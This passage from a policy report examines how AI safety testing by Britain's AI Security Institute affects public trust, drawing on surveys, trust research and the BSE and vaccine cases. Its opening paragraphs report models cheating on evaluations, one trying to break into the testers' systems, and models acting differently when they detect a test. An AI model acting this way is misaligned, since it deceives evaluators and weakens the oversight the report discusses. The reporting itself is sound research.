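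Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is if the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it. Some searched the internet for solutions and others attacked computers outside the exercise. In one test, which AISI had mistakenly made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. For someone worried about safety, that attempt matters more than the score it might have inflated. AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand and believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published results, but they warn that pressure to work fast may leave other testers too little time for such checks.

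A model might also hide its abilities. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no reasoning about deliberately doing badly, though in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote before it changed its name in 2025, called the science of evaluation "too nascent" for outside tests to certify a model as safe, and the later findings give little reason to revise that judgement.

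Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it is safe, because testers can see the dangerous behaviour happen. Tests are also better suited to comparing models. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's protections as those of another released six months earlier. A buyer could reasonably prefer the model that is harder to break without believing that it is safe, just as car buyers use crash ratings to compare cars.

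### How far the results travel

None of the surveys discussed here shows how many people have heard of AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97 per cent were aware of AI. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* found that 61 per cent of people surveyed in November 2024 had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Probably fewer have heard of AISI, the government unit that tests those models.

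ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 74 per cent support for turning AISI into a regulator. ControlAI campaigns for limits on AI. People can also support an institution they first hear of in the question, just as people in Cincinnati gave opinions on a law that did not exist.

A pollster could estimate how many people have heard of AISI by also asking about an invented body with a similar name. If 25 per cent of people said they had heard of AISI and 15 per cent said they had heard of the invented body, the true figure for AISI would be about 12 per cent, assuming that 15 per cent of those who hadn't heard of AISI also said they had.

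Low recognition would not be surprising, because AISI mainly addresses governments. For its first two years, it shared results primarily within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, was AISI's first public assessment of frontier AI trends. Its results do not name models or companies, so a parent could not use it to learn about the chatbot her son uses.

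AISI left the models unnamed because it wanted to describe the whole field rather than rank companies, and it withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. It has named models elsewhere, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview in its work on cheating, but few people outside the field will read an article about the reasoning logs of cyber agents.

A reader who did find the results would still have to interpret them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's press release on the trends report, combines in one sentence the finding that every system remained vulnerable and the claim that "huge strides are being made". Both can be true, and a reader could be either reassured or alarmed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to report enough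 for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The international network's guide presents testing as a route to trust but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

Public trust may not depend on people having heard of AISI. Few airline passengers can name the body that certifies aircraft. They fly because planes rarely crash and they assume someone competent has checked. However, an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe plane, whereas AISI cannot keep a model off the market, so people who assume that someone has approved their chatbot are mistaken.

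### Whom people trust, and why

In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a model of trust that researchers still use widely. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions without being able to monitor or control them. How much we trust someone depends partly on our general readiness to trust people and partly on how we judge that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is wanting to do us good apart from any profit in it, and integrity is keeping to principles we find acceptable. The outcome of trusting someone then changes how we judge them next time.

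They were writing about people who work together, so applying the model to strangers and public bodies is an extension, but it shows why someone might trust one kind of tester and doubt another:

| Tester | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Knows its own models best | Earns money by releasing them | Has a motive to play down bad results |
| Minister | Depends on advisers | Answers to voters, but wants growth | May delay bad news before an election |
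| Independent expert | Skilled, but needs access to the models | Has no obvious stake | May have worked for the companies, or hope to |

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had "not so much", 21 per cent had some and 3 per cent had a lot. Quinnipiac did not ask why. Doubts about the companies' competence are unlikely to be the main reason, since most of the same sample were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, and people seldom fear the products of a company they consider incompetent. If people doubt the companies' motives and honesty, a company cannot remove those doubts by publishing more technically impressive tests of its own models.

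In December 2025, YouGov surveyed a national sample of UK adults for *UK Compass*, on behalf of the research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. Eighty per cent distrusted the government's ability to control AI and 18 per cent trusted it. Trust was 16 per cent among white British respondents and 31 per cent among those from ethnic minorities. The report attributes the distrust to a fear that industry has captured politicians, and an NHS clinician in one focus group described Labour's position as one "written by the tech industry". That explanation concerns the government's integrity, whereas the survey question was about its ability. The report also offers campaigners advice on messages, so its explanation needs independent checking.

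In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first, but even with three choices each, only 48 per cent of respondents picked them. Thirty-three per cent picked a new federal agency, 21 per cent picked AI companies, and 17 per cent trusted none of the bodies on the list. The experts option also described no particular organisation, which made it more appealing than a real institute with a budget, a director with past employers, and a record of mistakes.

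In Britain, 73 per cent of adults told the science department that scientists should take an active role in informing policy debates. A 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Respondents had more confidence in universities and research institutions than in governments or commercial firms to develop and use AI in the public interest. Forty-six per cent were willing to trust AI systems themselves. The figure was 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones, which include most of the countries that test AI models.

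AISI doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because it employs scientists, belongs to the government, and has recruited from the companies whose models it tests. People's trust in it may depend on which of these facts they hear first.

### Whether a trusted tester changes minds

Most UK residents say that oversight would reassure them, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). But people are poor at predicting what will change their minds. To find out whether a label or test result increases trust, researchers have to show it to some people, chosen at random, and compare their trust with that of people who did not see it.

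Few studies have tested whether safety testing earns public trust in AI. In a 2023 study, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a label certifying that an auditor had checked them. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially where the stakes were high. In interviews with 12 other people, the researchers found that a label could ease worries about data protection but did less for worries about how well the system worked. Safety testers measure how well a system works, so this small sample suggests that a label would help least with the worries their tests address.

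In a preregistered online experiment, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found in 2024 that a trust seal had no general effect on participants' trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the idea that people have to trust a tester before its results can persuade them. It isn't proof, because the researchers could randomly assign the seal but not people's trust in the issuer, and people who trust one institution may be more trusting in general.

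Both studies tested favourable labels. A more useful design for a taskforce would show one group a report that a model had passed, another a report that it had failed, and a third no report. Shane Johnson and colleagues ran a similar choice experiment in 2020 on internet-connected devices such as cameras. Most of the security labels they tested made people more likely to choose a device, but a label that implied weak security did not. People were evidently responding to the content of the labels and not only to their presence. None of these studies shows how much a real government test result would shift national opinion.

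Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the tester's honesty. Suppose that a listener thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. She also believes that the tests never raise a false alarm. The table gives the chance she should put on the model being dangerous after the tester reports that it found nothing wrong:

| What she believes about the tester | Tests detect 60% of dangerous models | Tests detect 90% |
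|---|---|---|
| It publishes every result | 29% | 9% |
| It hides half of its bad results | 41% | 35% |
| It hides all of its bad results | 50% | 50% |

Better tests reassure people a great deal if they think the tester publishes every result, but hardly at all if they suspect it hides half of the bad ones. A government that spends all its money on improving the tests and none on proving that it publishes every result may therefore see little change in public belief. Unless they think the tester exaggerates danger to win funding, even people who suspect a cover-up will believe a report of danger, because a tester that hides bad results has no reason to invent one.

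Most of what AISI has to report is bad news. It has found ways past the protections of every system it has tested, and attempted cheating in every model it has checked for it. If everyone heard and believed these results, more people would probably conclude that AI models are unsafe. Testing could then increase trust in AISI but reduce trust in the models, whereas ministers hoped in 2023 that safety work would drive adoption.

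### One office that promotes AI and tests it

In its early lessons, AISI argued that outside evaluations gain legitimacy from "their independence and absence of conflicts of interest". Its own position has been awkward by that standard since July 2026, when it came under the same office as the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office assigned to lead AI adoption across the public sector. The Cabinet Office did not say that AISI would answer to the taskforce, but Jade Leung holds posts in both.

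Suppose the taskforce plans to put an AI adviser into job centres in March, and in February AISI finds that claimants can trick it into revealing other people's records. Without anyone ordering a cover-up, a senior official might ask for another round of tests, or suggest that the summary begin with how much safer the model is than the last one. Either request could be proper, but an outsider could not tell whether caution or the launch date had prompted it.

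In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. Japan separated its nuclear safety agency from the ministry that promoted nuclear power only after the Fukushima accident. Both governments came to regard combining the roles as a mistake, but these cases do not show that separating them restored public trust.

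There is better evidence that conflicts of interest distort results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, they could not say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

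AI companies don't pay AISI, but it depends on them to voluntarily let it test models before release. A company that disliked a published finding could be slower to share its next model. Moving AISI to a different office wouldn't reduce this pressure, which may be at least as strong as the pressure from the taskforce.

Keeping the functions together has advantages. A warning from inside the prime minister's office can reach him faster, and AISI's letter to Andy Burnham preceded his new Cabinet committee on AI. Officials who buy AI for public services can learn about a flaw before they sign the contract. AISI can use secret intelligence about attackers, which a university could not easily obtain. And because AISI licenses nothing, it cannot approve a dangerous model to promote growth, as a captured regulator could. That advantage would disappear if the government made AISI a regulator, as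 ControlAI wants.

The conflict also existed before the move. AISI was previously part of the science department, which promoted AI too. In 2025 AISI summed up its own work as helping the country to "stay safe while realising AI's enormous potential", and those two aims conflict only when a test shows that a popular model is dangerous.

Britain has dealt with a similar problem in economic forecasting while keeping the forecaster close to government. The Treasury used to produce the forecasts behind its own budgets, but since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility has produced them. The Office still depends on the Treasury for money and on other departments for data, but it has a legal duty to publish its own judgement. Parliament could similarly require AISI to publish its findings within a fixed time, set its budget several years ahead, and bar ministers from dismissing its director over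 an unwelcome result. The public would then have some evidence of AISI's integrity beyond its own assurances.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002 that more trust is the wrong aim. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. O'Neill thinks people should trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, judging them by whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman used a similar list to explain what makes people trust, whereas O'Neill uses hers to ask whether that trust is justified.

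Certification can mislead the public when the checks behind it are weak. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman reported that websites carrying a well-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The issuer's checks were lax, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

The Tony Blair Institute also asks for "justified trust", and says marketing alone cannot produce it. But it wants justified trust to accelerate adoption, and evidence may give people reason not to adopt a model. Suppose half the public trusts each of two models, one much safer than the other. An advertising campaign would raise trust in both to 70 per cent. An honest test report would instead raise trust in the safer model to 65 per cent and cut trust in the other to 25 per cent. Average trust would rise by 20 points after the campaign and fall by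 5 after the report, but only the report would help people choose the safer model.

O'Neill is also wary of transparency as a remedy. Publishing a lot of material does not help people who cannot assess it, and it can make the important information harder to find. Evidence helps when they, or someone they have reason to rely on, can check it. For an AI test, that might mean letting a second laboratory repeat it and publishing whether the results agree.

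When a test finds a model unsafe, O'Neill's argument implies that public trust in the model should fall and that officials should let it. Officials may have good reason to wait briefly before publishing the result. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before disclosing it, so that criminals don't learn of it first. After the wait, users need to know which model is unsafe, what kind of harm it can do, and what they should do about it, but they don't need the prompts that produced the harm.

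When AISI finds a fault in a model, the public also needs to know whether the company has fixed it or is still selling the model unchanged. If the model is still on sale and nobody has the power to stop it, people who trust AISI's finding will have good reason to distrust the company and the ministers who left AISI without that power. If ministers judged a taskforce by public confidence, it would have to record this result as a failure, even though its test had found the fault.

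## What government communication can do to public opinion

Few people hear the results of safety tests, so a government that wants to influence opinion about AI may address the public directly. In experiments, messages about expert agreement readily change people's estimates of what experts think, but have much less effect on what people believe themselves. When officials admit that a technology has a drawback, people may become less willing to accept it but trust the officials more.

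### The deficit model

The deficit model holds that people worry about a technology because they lack facts about it. Social scientists usually use the term as a criticism. If the model were right, a government could calm people by teaching them, and the people who knew most would worry least. ITPro's 2023 article relied on a version of the model when it suggested that clear assessments of risk would improve public perception of AI.

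In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science. But on a disputed topic, greater knowledge can go with deeper division. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested the scientific literacy and numeracy of 1,540 Americans and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. Those with the highest scores were the most divided by cultural outlook. Kahan attributes this to skilled reasoners being better at finding arguments for what their own group already believes.

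The public may also know something that officials don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria, and the government stopped farmers there from selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because caesium soon becomes locked into clay soils. But the hills have acid, peaty soils, where plants keep absorbing it, and the last restrictions ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had good reasons to distrust the scientists, who had been too certain and had ignored what farmers told them about the land and how sheep graze on it.

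Teaching can change opinions when people know little and haven't taken sides. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught American students the science behind genetically modified food over five weeks. The students came to view it more favourably and as less risky. Many people know as little about AI evaluations as those students did about genetics, so good explanations could have some effect.

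They would not address every worry, however. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of people in a British study deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. A woman who doesn't want a chatbot to keep her medical details will not change her mind because tests showed that the model couldn't help someone make a bomb. Kate Devlin of King's argues that people need "meaningful ways to consent", including a way to opt out, which communication alone cannot provide.

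### Telling people that experts agree

Consensus messaging is a more targeted form of teaching. Instead of explaining the evidence, the sender gives one fact about the people who have studied it. Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed the best-known account, the gateway belief model, for climate change. It has four steps:

1. People underestimate how many climate scientists think that humans are causing climate change.
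2. They read that 97 per cent of climate scientists think so, and raise their estimate.
3. Because they now see more agreement among scientists, they become more convinced that climate change is real and human-caused, and worry about it more.
4. Those beliefs make them more willing to support public action.

In 2019 van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and Edward Maibach published a replication with 6,301 Americans. Participants estimated scientific agreement before and after either reading the message or doing an unrelated task. The message raised their estimates by more than ten percentage points. Its effects on the later steps were in the predicted direction but much smaller. Conservatives did not reject the message, as some critics had feared they would.

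Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments that tested messages about scientific agreement on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The messages raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but strengthened their own factual beliefs by only 0.12. The average person who read a message gave a higher estimate than about 71 per cent of those who hadn't, and held the belief more strongly than about 55 per cent of them, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. There were too few experiments on vaccination to reach a conclusion about it.

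Part of the larger effect may be repetition, since someone who reads "97 per cent" and is then asked for a percentage can repeat the number without believing it. The causal chain is also hard to prove, because researchers randomly assign the message but not the change in perceived agreement that is supposed to produce the other effects. Kahan reanalysed the group's original 2015 study and pointed out that people who had read the message did not support public action significantly more than those who hadn't. The 2019 replication had almost six times as many people and could detect smaller effects, but a later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries again found no direct effect on support for action.

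The strongest evidence for publicising expert consensus comes from a nine-month study in the Czech Republic by Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022). They surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that about 90 per cent trusted the Covid vaccines. The public's most common guess was 50 per cent. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of people the true figure, and nine months later that group's vaccination rate was still about four percentage points higher than that of the others. But the doctors did agree, the public had badly underestimated their agreement, and anyone who was persuaded could book an appointment.

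### Why the method fits AI poorly

A government cannot honestly announce an expert consensus on AI safety, because experts have not reached one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, records disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences about the long-term effects of advanced AI. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad.

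A government could write two accurate messages from that survey. "Up to half of AI researchers see at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe" would alarm people, and "two-thirds of AI researchers expect more good than harm" would reassure them. A government citing the 97 per cent consensus on climate change has much less choice of message.

Researchers come closer to agreement on vaguer claims. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts can agree with that statement while disagreeing about how large the risks are. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the main arguments for such risks, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources.

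Another difficulty is that experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, and their knowledge may not be the only reason. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024 and found that 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17 per cent of the public. This gap gives the deficit model only limited support, because optimism also varied among the experts, who all knew the field. Of the men, 63 per cent were optimistic, compared with 36 per cent of the women. Many of the experts also earn their living from AI, which may affect their views.

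Disagreement is greatest over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. According to Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*, some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others mean that AI does the whole job alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since programmers use one generation of models to help write the next.

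Campaigners use consensus messages. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces its case with "Experts agree". Conjecture had wanted the 2023 taskforce to tell the public something similar on its proposed dashboard. A campaign group can withstand the objection that other experts disagree, but if a government unit makes the claim and a well-known professor publicly contradicts it, people may also doubt what the unit tells them about its own tests.

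### Admitting uncertainty and bad news

Officials often fear that the public will stop trusting them if they admit what they don't know. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration, presented as a single number, with a range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. Those who saw a range or warning understood that the figures were uncertain. Their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

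A testing body could follow this advice easily. If a model's protections failed in seven out of ten attempts, testers could report a failure rate of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 35 to 93 per cent. The range is very wide, but a reader can see that the protections are unreliable and that ten attempts are not many. She would learn much less from "Testing suggests there may be some weaknesses". The experiments concerned routine statistics, though, and people may respond differently to uncertainty about something that could hurt them.

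Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a Covid vaccine. Some descriptions were vague and reassuring, while others openly disclosed the vaccine's good or bad features. People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to have the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

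An AI taskforce would therefore have reason to hide a model's faults if ministers judged it by people's willingness to use AI, but reason to disclose them if ministers judged it by whether people believed its next announcement. Petersen and colleagues measured responses right after people read about the vaccine, so they could not show how long the extra trust would last. The history of cattle disease in Britain shows what can happen over a decade.

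### Reassurance about British beef

In late 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE. In February 1989 a working party of scientists under Richard Southwood reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials quoted the first judgement for years as though it were settled science.

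The government destroyed sick cattle and, from 1989, kept the most infectious organs out of human food, but it also told people there was nothing to worry about. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

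Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the public inquiry into BSE ("mad cow disease"), which reported in October 2000. He concluded that ministers had not lied, because they sincerely believed the risk to people was remote. But their fear of an irrational public scare had shaped what they said, and the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people, the public felt betrayed and stopped believing what the government said about risk. Phillips wrote that credibility depends on trust, trust on openness, and that openness requires officials to admit uncertainty where it exists.

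Reassurance also weakened the precautions. Phillips found that nobody had properly explained to the people enforcing the rules, including those in slaughterhouses, that humans might be at risk. A worker who believes that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to take care to remove every piece of spinal cord. Similarly, if officials tell hospitals that an AI model is safe, a nurse may stop checking its summaries, even though those checks helped make it safe to use.

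An inquiry cannot show how much trust the government would have kept if it had warned people in 1990. Farmers would certainly have lost money, and most people who ate beef never became ill. The damage came from stating a provisional judgement as a certainty. If Gummer had said that the risk was probably small but unproven, and explained the rules meant to reduce it, he would have had much less to retract.

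### Who did what in the vaccine programme

The 2023 AI taskforce took the Vaccine Taskforce as its model, but that body was not responsible for public confidence in vaccines. Ministers set it up in April 2020 to find promising vaccines, buy enough of them and build up manufacturing. It dealt with the public mainly to find volunteers for trials. Other bodies did most of the work that affected confidence:

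| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| Vaccine Taskforce | Secure the supply of vaccines |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Judge whether each vaccine was safe and effective, and watch for side effects |
| Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation | Advise who should get which vaccine, and when |
| NHS | Invite people, answer their questions and give the injections |
| Office for National Statistics and university teams | Measure willingness and the reasons for refusal |

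This division was useful because the taskforce had committed public money to particular vaccines and wanted them to succeed. The regulator had not bought the vaccines and could refuse to approve them, so its approval gave people a reason for confidence that the taskforce's enthusiasm could not. No public body in Britain has been given the same power to refuse approval for AI models.

Surveys of vaccine hesitancy poorly predicted what people did. In the autumn of 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, Daniel Freeman and colleagues asked 5,114 British adults whether they would take one. About 72 per cent were willing, 17 per cent very unsure and 12 per cent strongly hesitant. By early 2022 more than 90 per cent of people aged 12 and over had had a first dose. If the rate among adults was the same, nearly two-thirds of those who had been unsure or hesitant must have been vaccinated,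 even if everyone who had been willing was too.

Messages probably explain only part of this. People had seen friends and relatives vaccinated without harm, the NHS made vaccination easy, and travel rules favoured the vaccinated. Freeman's team tested ten short texts about the vaccines on 18,855 adults in early 2021. None changed the minds of people who were willing or merely doubtful. Among the strongly hesitant, stressing the personal benefit worked better than stressing the benefit to others.

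The programme also had to announce bad news. On 7 April 2021 the regulator reported 79 cases of a rare type of blood clot, 19 of them fatal, after 20 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. Officials showed charts comparing the risks and benefits by age, and advised offering people under 30 a different vaccine where possible. Hesitancy in the national surveys stayed low that spring. Officials could name the product, say who was most at risk and offer an alternative, which helped. AISI's trends report leaves the models unnamed and has no information on who is most at risk or what they could use instead.

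National uptake of the Covid-19 vaccine was high, but it differed widely between groups. By 11 March 2021, 91 per cent of white British people aged 70 and over in England had received a first dose, compared with 59 per cent of black African people of the same age.

Use of AI is an even worse measure of agreement than vaccination. In December 2025 YouGov found that 75 per cent of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity and only 18 per cent trusted it to make decisions or take actions, yet 34 per cent used it frequently. By October 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half were using it every week. People usually choose to be vaccinated, but they may use AI because their employer bought it or their search engine now includes it.

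### Experiments on AI risk messages

Some researchers and campaigners have argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about that risk but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more in every case.

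A government can therefore warn about extreme risks without making people forget the ordinary ones, at least over the length of an experiment. The experiments did not test the effect of months of such headlines, or of a warning from a prime minister. People might discount the warning because it comes from a politician, or take it more seriously because a prime minister has access to secret intelligence.

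The effects of warnings are harder to isolate outside the laboratory. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week in which AI researchers publicly warned of disaster. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Worry may have grown because of the warnings, the summer's break-ins or what people had heard about jobs.

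Research on health gives some idea of what makes a warning useful. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found that messages designed to frighten change attitudes and behaviour modestly on average, and work better when they also tell people what they can do. Most warnings about advanced AI don't do this, because a reader who believes them can do little beyond writing to her MP. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did at least give people something to do when he advised them in early December to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack, as The Week reported.

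### AISI's letter of November 2026

The government's tone had changed a great deal by then. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, in February 2025, Kyle said "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he also listed serious risks. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. In the statement printed in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI was the best-funded body of its kind and worked closely with Anthropic, but did not say whether the report was true. A month later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said he shared people's anxiety about jobs and their children's future and wanted to "convey honesty".

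The warning on 30 November was much starker. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had written to Burnham the day before in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and he asked them to publish the letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's central judgement that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though AISI remained "highly uncertain". AISI had found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

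According to Inc. Russia, the letter supports this with figures from the companies. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from half a day's work at the start of the year. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check them, and a missed error could affect the next generation of models.

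The letter also gives reasons for doubt. Progress could slow if companies run short of computing power or new training data, or if AI cannot interpret ambiguous results by itself. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own estimates. Phillips recommended this kind of openness, which is very different from a minister posing with a beefburger to reassure the public.

The uncertainty became less prominent as the warning spread. The Straits Times printed "highly uncertain". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* says the institute believes its conclusion "though is not certain", which sounds much more confident. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives AISI's conclusion without the qualification. The government's own press release, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also omits it, saying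 only that it "looks like" the world could be approaching such a moment. Ministers had treated Southwood's caveat in much the same way, but this time the omission makes the danger seem greater.

AISI could have made its uncertainty harder to overlook by giving a number. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent and "likely" about 55 to 75 per cent. The letter's "could" is not on the scale, and readers might take it to mean 5 per cent or 50. But nobody has data on how often AI escapes oversight, so readers might mistake a figure based on judgement for a measurement. A range with an explanation, such as "between 10 and 40 per cent, and our staff disagree", would show readers what AISI thinks and how little it knows.

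YouGov's British surveys of September and October came too early to measure the response to the letter. A later survey could not easily separate the letter's effect from that of other events that week. The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline a few days earlier, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model on the day the letter appeared. An experiment could isolate the effect better. Researchers could show some people the letter's main sentence with "highly uncertain", others the same sentence without it, and others a version with a range, then ask how worried they were and how much they trusted AISI. If van der Bles and colleagues' results apply, the range should reduce trust in AISI less than "highly uncertain" does.

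### When informing becomes persuading

Informing the public means trying to help people decide, while persuading them means trying to bring them to a particular decision. The same message can serve either aim, but the aims differ in what counts as failure. Suppose a council publishes a clear account of an AI system that sorts housing applications, and residents understand it but reject the system. The council has failed if it wanted to persuade them to accept the system, but not if it wanted to inform them.

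By this test, British ministers have often intended to persuade. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised in February 2025 that AISI would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". The Tony Blair Institute found that 39 per cent of British adults saw AI as an economic risk and 20 per cent saw it as an economic opportunity, and described a gap between the government's agenda and public attitudes. Ministers could also close that gap by changing the agenda. A warning can also be a form of persuasion. Burnham published AISI's letter on the day he called for international guardrails, and the letter helped his case.

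Governments may persuade openly when the evidence is strong, and few people object to campaigns against drink-driving, for example. In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on van der Bles's experiments, advised scientists to "inform and not persuade", disclose uncertainty and say how good the evidence is. They accepted that persuasion is sometimes appropriate, but thought people who notice it will trust the source less.

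British rules allow government persuasion within limits. The Civil Service Code requires officials to be honest, objective and politically impartial. Under guidance for government communicators, publicity should also be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical", relevant to the government's responsibilities and good value for money. The Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising on television and radio but exempts public service advertisements by government departments. Before the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, the government spent about £9 million on a leaflet recommending a vote to remain. This was lawful because the restrictions applied only in the last 28 days before the vote.

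The rules on false certainty are stricter for advertisements. In 2010 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned two government press advertisements on climate change that rewrote nursery rhymes. In one, Jack and Jill found no water because of a drought. The authority accepted that climate change was real, but ruled that the advertisements had stated predictions about extreme weather more confidently than the science allowed. Advertisements claiming that AI models are safe, or that they are about to escape human control, would probably face the same objection.

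These rules don't cover the choice of what to publish and when, so every sentence in a campaign can be accurate while unwelcome results go unpublished. The Advertising Standards Authority also doesn't review speeches and press releases, where the public has heard most of what ministers say about AI. AISI's letter became public within a day because the prime minister wanted it to. In September, a UK parliamentary committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to reply to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when the committee's members would be away.

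## What happens when members of the public deliberate

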